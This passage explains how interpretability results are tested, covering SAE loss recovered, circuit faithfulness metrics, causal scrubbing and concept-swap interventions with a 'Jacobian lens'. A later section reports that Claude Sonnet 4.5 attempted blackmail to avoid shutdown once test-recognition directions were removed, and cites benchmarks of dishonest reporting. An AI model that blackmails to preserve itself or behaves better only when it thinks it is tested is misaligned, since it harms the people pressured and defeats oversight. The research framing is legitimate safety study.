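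Even a perfect score would not show that an SAE had explained anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct every vector exactly with one active feature at a time, but it would be a lookup table with no structure to learn from.

In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a less extreme case, in which a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and the remaining layers draw whatever those numbers specify. An SAE trained on the later layers would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because those combinations of numbers keep recurring in the data. The features could reconstruct the activations well, but the later layers contain no concept of a giraffe. Given suitable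 numbers, they could draw a unicorn even if none had appeared in training. Understanding how the network draws would require the fifty numbers.

The commenter nostalgebraist replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks, but only about one at a time. An SAE with a limited dictionary has no room for a thousand animals for every task, so it may do better to learn the fifty underlying numbers for each. This is a reason to hope that SAEs find the right variables in language models, but loss recovered can't confirm it, because a dictionary of animals and a dictionary of underlying numbers could both score well.

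More recent figures come from Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replaced one of its MLP layers with a transcoder trained to imitate that layer. The loss rose to that of a checkpoint saved after only 25% of the training data. With an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, the loss matched a checkpoint at about 10%. These are rough estimates, since the loss on the test text didn't fall steadily from one checkpoint to the next. They also aren't quite comparable with the GPT-4 figure, because a checkpoint from partway through a long run usually performs worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. All of these figures, including the one for GPT-4, come from a substitution at one layer, but a full account of a model would have to replace every layer at once.

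### Activations simulated from explanations

A low loss after an SAE substitution shows that the features carry much of the information the model needs. People may still not know what the features mean, since the SAE can compute their activations without a human explanation. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao proposes a way to test such explanations. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature activates, use only that explanation to predict the feature's activations on new text, and replace the real activations in the model with the predictions. If the explanations are right and complete, the model should perform as well as before.

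Paulo and Belrose ran this test on their transcoder, which had 32,768 features, 32 of which could be active on each token. As in the study by Heap and colleagues, a language model explained each feature, here in a single sentence. Another language model, Llama 3 8B, then used the explanation to rate from zero to ten how strongly the feature should activate on the last token of a new passage. The researchers rescaled these ratings so that each feature's predicted activations had roughly the same distribution as its real ones, kept the 32 highest, and passed them to the part of the transcoder that produces the layer's output.

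When the researchers simulated every feature, the model did about as well as a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the data, and about as well as when they set the layer's output to zero. The explanations therefore scored close to zero on the loss-recovered scale. When the researchers simulated only a random subset of the features, the model did worse than if they had set those features to zero.

In the comparison with GPT-4, both altered models performed roughly like one with a tenth of the training, yet one substitution recovered 98.2% of the loss and the other almost none. Much of the difference must come from the ablation, because zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's performance, while zeroing one MLP layer removes only what that layer adds.

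The explanations failed mainly because they were too broad. On any token, more than 32,700 of the features should be inactive. If the predictor wrongly activates 1% of those, it produces over 300 false activations, about ten times the number of real ones. Paulo and Belrose measured an error rate of around 20%, which implies more than 6,500 false activations per token. Their rescaling zeroed most of these, but also many correct ones. An explanation such as "words about money" can sound right to someone reading it beside a few good examples and still be useless for predicting when the feature should be inactive.

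The procedure may explain part of the failure. The simulations needed 327 million separate predictions, which limited Paulo and Belrose to 10,000 passages, and they suspect that a larger sample would have let them rescale the ratings more accurately. When they rescaled using the real distribution of activations on the test passages, the model did better than with the layer zeroed. They also suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar features, to bring out how the two differ.

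Gao acknowledges that results this close to zero create an incentive problem. A researcher who adopts a stricter test may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one, so Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour. He thinks researchers could get as far as an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, if they designed good metrics and then worked to improve their scores. Greenblatt named a similar target in 2023. He would be very impressed if researchers could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 Medium well enough that the model still performed as well as GPT-2 Small when explanations replaced components throughout the model.

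## Whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and small

Researchers who look for circuits don't try to explain a whole model. They study one behaviour at a time, and test a proposed circuit by ablating components and checking whether the behaviour survives. A circuit can have four properties:

- It is *sufficient* if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything outside it.
- It is *necessary* if the behaviour breaks down when they ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model alone.
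- It is *complete* if it contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including any backups.
- It is *minimal* if it contains nothing superfluous.

In circuit papers, "faithfulness" often means only that the circuit is sufficient, which is a weaker claim than that it matches the model's real computation. Suppose a model has a primary component $P$ that supplies the right answer, a backup $B$ that supplies it only when $P$ fails to, and a component $Z$ that is unrelated to the task.

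| Proposed circuit | Sufficient? | Necessary? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| $B$ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| $P$ and $B$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $P$, $B$ and $Z$ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

$P$ is sufficient but not necessary, because $B$ takes over when $P$ is ablated. $B$ also passes the sufficiency test, even though it does nothing when the model runs normally, because the test ablates $P$ and so switches $B$ on. When a computation instead has two steps in sequence, each step is necessary but neither is sufficient.

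Backups also complicate the test of minimality. Removing $B$ from the pair changes nothing while $P$ still works, so a naive test would discard it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, therefore count a component as needed if it makes a difference once some other part of the circuit is gone. Their test of completeness uses the same idea. If $F$ measures performance on the task, $M$ is the whole model and $C$ is the circuit, then

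$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should still perform alike after researchers remove the same components from both. With $P$ as the circuit and $K = \{P\}$, the circuit has nothing left while the model still answers correctly, which exposes the missing backup.

### The indirect-object circuit

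Wang and colleagues developed these criteria for their study of how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. They found 26 attention heads that work roughly as follows:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this to steer attention away from "John".
3. The "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

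"Interpretability in the Wild" measured performance by the difference between the model's scores for the two names, before the model converts them into probabilities. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the circuit alone, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

When the researchers ablated all the name movers, the model's score fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the model differently. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. When the researchers instead built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. Most of these sets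 mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so the circuit was incomplete in a way the researchers could not explain.

A simpler circuit without the backups had a gap of 0.1 on the sufficiency test, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit. The simpler circuit also lacked two heads that push against the right answer, which probably helped its score. A researcher who tested only sufficiency would have chosen the less complete circuit.

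The circuit also depends on MLP layers, which it doesn't explain. The researchers left all of them running, and the model could not do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first. The commenter who pressed Gao on what "full understanding" means said that backups and opposing heads had made him less optimistic about robust arguments of this kind.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests where a computation happens. An explanation usually also includes a claim about what each component represents, and Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, describes a way to test both claims at once. If the explanation is right, and two inputs match in everything a component is claimed to represent, then swapping that component's activations between them should not hurt the model's performance.

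Take a model that reads three numbers and decides whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher believes that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines their answers, and C is irrelevant. The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick an input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is yes.
2. Start at the end of the model, with D. Pick another input for which D should also give yes, such as (8, 0, 4).
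3. Work back to the components that feed D. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees with it on the second number, such as (2, 3, 6). C's activation can come from any input at all.
4. Do the same for whatever feeds A and B. A should need only the first number, so give it the 9 along with second and third numbers from an unrelated input.
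5. Run the model with all these replacements in place and compare its output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat many times and average.

If the explanation is right, A still outputs yes, B outputs no, and D outputs yes. If A uses the third number, contrary to the explanation, the model will start making mistakes.

More specific explanations allow more swaps, which makes the test harder to pass. Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether parentheses are balanced. On the scoring scale, 100% is the intact model's score and 0% is the score of a model tested against shuffled answers. An explanation of what three heads check scored 84% with one set of details about how some of them do it, 88% with another set, and 72% with both.

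The simple account of induction heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance, even on text chosen because induction was likely to help. The researchers raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the heads could match three consecutive tokens and use information from several extra paths. The test can therefore guide improvements, though the better explanation was also more complicated.

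Causal scrubbing replaces a component's activations with its activations on other inputs, not with a constant. Even if the component is irrelevant to the task, later layers might depend on its usual amount of variation, so a constant could disrupt them. Random swaps preserve that variation and break only its connection to the input.

The method can still pass a wrong explanation. If two properties always occur together in the data, it can't show which one a component detects. An explanation that leaves out opposing heads, like those in the indirect-object circuit, can also score too well, because removing them makes the remaining mechanism look stronger.

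Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote in a review that its main contribution was negative results, which led his team to abandon interpretability a few months after getting them. He still thought the method was the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, and suspected that others avoided it partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models that do modular arithmetic had held up quite well under a version of the test. Shlegeris had earlier admitted that he didn't really know what the percentages meant. A score of 50% might come from an explanation that is mostly right but misses several small factors, or from one that is basically wrong.

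### Circuits in weight-sparse models

Wang and colleagues froze the components outside their circuit at their average values over sentences with the same structure as the test sentences but three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each template, so the frozen components still carried information about the sentence's grammar. For their sparse models, Gao and colleagues used stricter averages over all the training text, which did not provide their circuits with this information.

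The researchers found it much easier to get good scores with another common method, which patches in activations from a paired prompt. In one of their tasks, the model must work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name in place everywhere and misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

| | Indirect-object circuit (2022) | String-closing circuit (2025) |
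|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small, which already existed | New model trained on Python with most weights at zero |
| Size | 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, with MLP layers unexplained | 12 nodes and 9 edges |
| Values outside the circuit | Averages over similar sentences | Averages over all training text |
| Sufficiency | 87% of the model's score | Nearly perfect on the task |
| Necessity and completeness | Backups found; a targeted search exposed large gaps | Across tasks, ablating the circuits severely harmed performance |
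| Extra computing cost | None | 100 to 1,000 times that of an equally capable ordinary model |

The necessity result is encouraging because it rules out a complete backup elsewhere in the model, but the test could miss a backup for a single step. If a circuit has two steps and only one has a backup, ablating both still destroys the behaviour. Finding that backup requires ablating parts of the circuit separately, as Wang and colleagues did.

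The circuits also vary in how separate they are from the rest of the model. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested to determine whether the model should close one bracket or two. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the researchers left out other attention channels and neurons with another 1,217. They thought someone could plausibly find the string-closing circuit without knowing the task in advance, but would struggle to find the nesting circuit that way.

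Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. They tested whether knowing that a feature was on or off was enough by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. This worked for some tasks but not others. A node that fails this test can still be comprehensible, since one node in the nesting circuit has three meaningful levels (outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list). They also found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced irrelevant nodes with random values from the training text than when they used the average.

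Both training and running these models take extra computing. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. The researchers think better software would help, but that even purpose-built chips couldn't eliminate all the extra computing. They found that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to interpret.

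We can learn little about GPT-2, let alone a commercial model, from small circuits in these specially trained models unless Gao is right that the techniques will extend to existing models. Two results give his guess some support. Sparse and ordinary models tend to predict the same tokens badly, with a correlation similar to that between two ordinary models trained from different random seeds. A weakness that the researchers predicted from the nesting circuit also appears in ordinary models of similar ability. Both are evidence that the models behave similarly, but two models can make the same mistakes through different mechanisms.

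More direct evidence comes from "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary one. The researchers train the sparse model so that they can switch between the two models partway through the ordinary model's computation and it still works. In two small tests, changing one feature in the sparse model and translating the change also pushed the ordinary model's prediction in the expected direction, though less strongly in one case. Both tests used a four-layer ordinary model and simple coding tasks. Gao's guess is therefore a reasonable research bet, but far from proven.

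*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this is not true of ordinary models. The result partly addresses a problem Gao admitted, which is that randomly chosen neurons and connections in his models were much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits.

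### Circuit tracing in production models

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses replacement models and attribution graphs to study existing production models.

A replacement never imitates the original perfectly. If an MLP layer's real output on a prompt is $m$ and the transcoders that stand in for it produce $\hat{m}$, the difference is an error term $e$:

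$$m = \hat{m} + e$$

Adding $e$ back at every layer guarantees that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features explain anything. The error terms have to appear in the graph as influences of unknown meaning. One way to score a graph is by the share of influence on the output that comes through features rather than error terms. If features contribute 6 units towards the model's answer and error terms contribute 2, the features account for 75%. This score measures only coverage, and the features could still produce the right output in the wrong way, as the transcoders did in the toy model with Boolean functions.

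Gao and colleagues, who propose a competing method, say that circuit tracing has produced circuits for a variety of behaviours in production models, but they describe two main gaps. It doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to trace each prompt separately to get a clean circuit, and a graph that explains one prompt may not explain another. A 2025 follow-up from Anthropic made progress on attention by tracing which features cause a head to attend to which others, but Gao and colleagues say the resulting circuits are usually not simple, because many heads share the computation.

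In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to scale to frontier models. Sparse training gives up scale to gain rigour. No method yet finds small circuits in a frontier model that pass a strict ablation test.

### Scores that depend on the method

Even for a single circuit in a single model, the score can depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested the indirect-object circuit, changing one choice at a time:

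- **Nodes or edges.** Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores.
- **Replacement values.** Activations from other sentences gave lower scores than averages did.
- **Token positions.** Ablating heads at every position gave lower scores than sparing them at the positions where the circuit uses them.
- **Sentence order.** The circuit scored higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

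Wang and colleagues reported 87%, but some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. The version closest to what they claimed, with edges and specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

The circuit's score also depended on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's margins in favour of the right name are 1 and 5 on two sentences, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging the margins first gives a perfect score, $6/6 = 100\%$. Scoring each sentence first gives 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Scoring each sentence first also produced substantially higher figures on the real circuit. Its scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

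Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct test of a circuit, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. They demonstrated this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys the information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing, so by that test it can be left out. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had looked imperfect when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three scored perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the correct circuit for the kind of ablation the methods relied on.

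A faithfulness score can be informative if the researcher says which task the circuit is meant to perform and chooses the ablation to suit it. For example, if the circuit is meant to explain why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, the ablation has to remove the information that a name comes next, but it can keep that information if the circuit is meant to explain only which name GPT-2 chooses. Scores from papers that chose different tasks or ablations are barely comparable.

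### Common tests since 2024

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. The circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test. In two others, removing 20% of the edges barely affected how well the circuit approximated the model, so those circuits were larger than they needed to be.

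*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a common benchmark with four tasks and five models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a ranking of components by importance. The benchmark then plots faithfulness against circuit size and measures the area under the curve, so researchers can't improve a method's score by reporting only the size at which it does best. The methods that did best either estimate each component's influence on the output or learn which components to keep.

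The other track tests whether a method can locate a particular variable in the model's activations, so that changing the variable changes the output as expected. In the best method, researchers supply training examples of the variable they want to find. SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark increased their confidence that the field has made real progress. The results support progress in finding circuits, but the SAE result counts against a method that many circuit studies rely on.

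Entrants in a competition later that year improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well for finding circuits. Because all entrants faced the same test, these gains are easier to trust than comparisons across papers. They don't settle Miller and colleagues' question of which ablation fits the claim a researcher wants to make.

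A good score on one set of prompts also doesn't show that a circuit is general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests indirect-object circuits that an automatic method found in GPT-2, each containing 5% of the model's edges. A circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 for faithfulness on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with filler, and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit found on sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. Anyone who claims to have found "the" indirect-object circuit should therefore test it on versions of the task that weren't used to find it.

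## Interventions that change behaviour as the explanation predicts

Ablation tests whether a behaviour survives when researchers remove part of the computation. A more demanding test is to change one step of the computation and predict how the model's output will change. Suppose someone asks a model for the currency of the country where Mount Fuji stands, and the proposed explanation is that the model first identifies Japan and then looks up its currency. If the explanation is right, replacing the model's internal representation of Japan with that of India should change the answer from "yen" to "rupee".

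Researchers describe many different outcomes as a successful intervention. They fall into roughly four grades:

| Grade | Result of swapping Japan for India |
|---|---|
| Some change | The answer is no longer "yen" |
| Named direction | "Rupee" becomes more likely |
| Named output | The answer is "rupee" |
| Predicted amount, little else disturbed | The score for "rupee" rises about as much as the explanation predicted, and unrelated abilities stay intact |

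Suppose, to invent some numbers, that there are fifty currencies the model might name. If the explanation is right, the swap changes the answer 90% of the time and produces "rupee" 70% of the time. If the explanation is wrong and the swap merely confuses the model, the answer still changes 60% of the time, but it is equally likely to be any of the other 49 currencies. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two probabilities:

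$$\text{some change: } \frac{0.9}{0.6} = 1.5 \qquad\qquad \text{"rupee": } \frac{0.7}{0.6/49} \approx 57$$

Ten independent observations of "some change" would provide as much evidence as one correct "rupee", since $1.5^{10} \approx 58$. Predicting only the direction of the change is also a weak test, because a random disturbance would make "rupee" more likely about half the time.

A confused model would probably favour common answers such as "dollar", so real ratios will differ. The calculation also considers only one alternative to the explanation, which is that the intervention confused the model. An intervention that directly pushed the model to say "rupee" would produce the same answer without showing whether the model reasons in steps.

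### Swapping an unspoken step

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic intervened on planned rhymes and multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied both behaviours again in newer Claude models, using a new tool, the *Jacobian lens*.

The lens assigns each token in the model's vocabulary a direction at every layer. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's output at that point or later, then average the results over a thousand ordinary texts. Pushing the activations along the "spider" direction makes the model somewhat more likely to output "spider" at some point. Researchers can also use the lens to check which directions are strongest in the activations on a given text.

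To swap two concepts, they put the two directions in a matrix $V$, measure the amounts $c$ of each in the activation vector $h$, and exchange them:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. If $h$ contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", then $h'$ contains 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of the vector stays the same.

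One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The specific answer they predicted ranked first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

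The "spider" direction might overlap with the direction for "8", so that swapping in "ant" also adds some "6". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should start to work at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the animals, the intermediate step, took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers.

In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Nanda considered the related possibility that the model does not work in steps at all. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could combine a general "Frenchness" with "is a capital city" and arrive at Paris in parallel. Swapping France should then work about as well as swapping Paris. Nanda thought this unlikely because, in Claude's middle layers,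 swapping the intermediate, such as France, worked much better than swapping the answer. But when he replicated the core results on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

For the rhyme test, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". The model continued "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line. When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

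The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative than the last word, because the "light" direction makes the model more likely to say "light" by construction. The researchers hadn't inserted "morning", and the model wrote it before reaching the rhyme, which suggests that it was choosing words to fit the ending. The explanation predicted that earlier words might adapt, but not which word would appear. So the rhyme meets the named-output grade, while "morning" only shows a change of the expected kind. This result is also a single worked example, whereas the two-step questions have a reported success rate.

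Another test had only two possible outputs. The model saw a history of choices between A and B and whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad, then had to choose again. Swapping the directions for "repeat" and "switch" reversed the choice, whether the model had been going to repeat or switch. A guess would be right half the time, so predicting the specific output adds little evidence here. Nanda still found the result particularly compelling because the plan appeared at the full stop that ended the user's message. He saw no good reason for the model to represent "repeat" or "switch" there unless it would use that decision later.

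### One swap, several questions

An intervention that only pushes the model towards one word can't produce different correct answers to different questions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap produced the specified output in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101 (53%).

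The swaps mostly failed when the original concept was weak in the activations. This is partly a result of the method, since a swap can only transfer as much of the concept as is already there. Number words did worst, and the researchers could not tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or whether the lens has the wrong directions for them. Doubling the strength also shows a gap in the explanation, which specifies which concept to swap but not how strongly, so it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

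According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once, while routine processing runs without it. The researchers argue that the lens directions play a similar role. If so, a swap should change answers that require the model to report or reason about something, but leave routine tasks unaffected.

They tested this on eight passages. In a Spanish passage, they swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The "Spanish" direction was active in all four tasks.

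In a test on line lengths, the researchers replaced every count in the forties with the corresponding count in the sixties. The results were similar across eleven passages.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| State the count | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the count | F | S |
| Continue the text with lines of the right length | Wraps at about the right column | Unchanged |

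The swap should have turned 46 into 66, so the model's answer was off by one. Predicting both what changes and what stays the same is much stronger evidence than predicting the changes alone, and these tests come close to the highest grade.

The weak point is the definition of a routine task. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define it as a task that doesn't depend on the lens directions, but then the prediction could never fail. They avoided this problem by choosing tasks where the distinction seemed clear, and they acknowledge that they can't yet say in advance whether an arbitrary task will depend on the directions.

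### Removing awareness of a test

Anthropic's subtraction of the test-recognition direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best-known intervention on a production model, has a lower grade. The explanation predicted only that misbehaviour would rise from zero, so the measured rise to 8% fits it no better than a rise to 2% or 60% would have.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with the lens. In their scenario, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. They gave Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the scenario and ran each one 30 times. They removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario".

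| | Unaltered model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in its reasoning that this was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

If the ablation made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance of all thirteen attempts falling in the altered group would be about one in 10,000. In the large majority of altered runs, the model still refused, on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. Recognising the test therefore explains some of the good behaviour, but far from all of it.

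Nanda's commentary describes the result as confounded. The intervention may only stop the model from writing that it is being tested. Once a model has written this, the statement becomes part of the text it reads and makes it more likely to behave well. The missing statement would then change the model's behaviour without any change in what the model had recognised beforehand.

He still expects that some effect would remain, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test alone led to blackmail 7% of the time, about four of those runs should have contained an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. This assumes that those runs were otherwise typical, which they may not have been. A cleaner experiment would give both versions of the model the same written reasoning and compare only what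 they do next.

### An effect of roughly the predicted size

One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes close to predicting how much behaviour will change. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections about ethical principles when interrupted during a task and asked for them. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they never trained it on how to act in that case. On transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, a score for dishonest reporting fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

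The researchers think the training had made concepts such as "honest" and "ethical" active while the model worked. If those concepts are responsible for the whole improvement, removing their directions should return the score to 0.25 and leave the untrained model as it was. They tested this on two benchmarks, the second of which used role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive:

| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained | Trained, directions removed | Untrained, directions removed |
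|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

On the first benchmark, the ablation undid 83% of the improvement ($0.15/0.18$) and had no effect on the untrained model, which is close to what the explanation predicts. On the second, it undid about 55% and also made the untrained model more deceptive. Some of the damage was therefore unrelated to the training, and the concepts on the list explain only part of the gain.

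### Dormant pathways

An intervention can produce the predicted output through a route the model never normally uses. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, and it applies even when researchers swap in activations from a real input.

Take an invented layer with two units, $u$ and $w$. Unit $u$ is 1 for Japan and −1 for India, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $w$, and would answer "rupee" if it were negative, but $w$ is 0 for both countries. The model's real answer comes from elsewhere. A researcher now looks for a single direction that controls the answer, and settles on the diagonal between the two units. Moving the Japan activations to India's position along that diagonal does this:

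$$(u, w) = (1, 0) \;\longrightarrow\; (0, -1)$$

The model outputs "rupee", as predicted, but the intervention has switched on a dormant pathway through $w$, which affects the answer but carries no information. The information is in $u$, which doesn't affect the answer.

A researcher can detect this by patching the two units separately. Patching $u$ changes nothing because nothing downstream uses it, and patching $w$ changes nothing because its value is the same for both countries. The Jacobian lens would also avoid the problem here, because it identifies directions by their effect on the output. It would identify only $w$, which is inactive on both inputs, so there would be nothing to swap. Real lens directions are noisy averages, so they offer less protection.

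Gurnee and colleagues did split their representations in this way. They found the representation of each unspoken step without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the step. They then separated it into a part that a few lens directions could express, usually 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Across 90 questions, swapping the small part gave the predicted answer 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers held the relevant lens directions at their normal values. The effect runs almost entirely through directions that are also active in ordinary use, though a dormant component could still be part of one of those directions.

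### Mappings that are too flexible

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a rule for matching the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues objected in 2025 that a flexible enough rule can make almost any algorithm fit.

At the first layer, the activations for the spider riddle still contain the words of the prompt, and the model has not yet worked anything out. A sufficiently powerful rule could decode the prompt, solve the riddle itself, and output "spider" as the value of the variable "animal". To set the variable to "ant", the rule could replace the activations with those from a riddle about ants. The model would then answer 6, and the intervention would appear to show that the first layer represents the animal, even though all the reasoning took place in the researchers' rule.

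Researchers can allow only simple rules, such as reading a variable off a single direction, but a model might store a variable in a more complicated way that a simple rule would miss. They can also fix the rule before they see the test questions, or check whether it works equally well on a random network. These precautions may still leave several candidate explanations, since two different algorithms aligned perfectly with Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network.

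The Jacobian lens is fairly rigid by this standard. Its directions come from one matrix per layer, which the researchers calculated on general text, so it has little capacity to solve riddles itself, though they did choose the layers and the strength of some interventions. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. A second method, patching with concept vectors derived from simple averages of activations, worked at the same depths. Nanda thought this ruled out many ways the result could be spurious.

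### Compensation

An intervention can fail even when the explanation is right. Other components may take over when researchers disturb a mechanism, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small did. A later layer may also recompute the original concept and write it back.

Researchers can keep the change in place across many layers, as Gurnee and colleagues did in most of their swaps. Making the change larger is riskier because, as Nanda points out in a commentary, a lens direction only approximates the concept. Ablating the direction therefore removes only part of the concept, and subtracting more of it removes more of the concept but also increases the error from the approximation.

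Compensation makes failed interventions hard to interpret, but it is a much weaker objection to successful ones. If other components push the model back towards "spider" and it still answers 6, the swap has overcome them. Compensation can still make the measured effect smaller. If some of the model's recognition of the test survived the ablation, the 7% blackmail rate could underestimate how much the model relied on that recognition.

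### States the model never met in training

A model that represents "ant" internally while processing text about an animal that spins webs is in a state that probably never occurred during training. Its response may show how it behaves when its internal state is abnormal, rather than how it normally works.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this concern into one of two conditions for a faithful explanation. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If $\Delta \ell_y$ is the observed change in the score for output $y$, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell_y$ is the predicted change, then

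$$|\Delta \ell_y - \hat{\Delta} \ell_y| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$ that the researchers set. If a concept contributes 2.0 to a score, halving it should lower the score by 1.0. An observed drop of 0.9 would pass with a tolerance of 0.2, and a drop of 0.3 would fail. This is the "predicted amount" grade in exact form.

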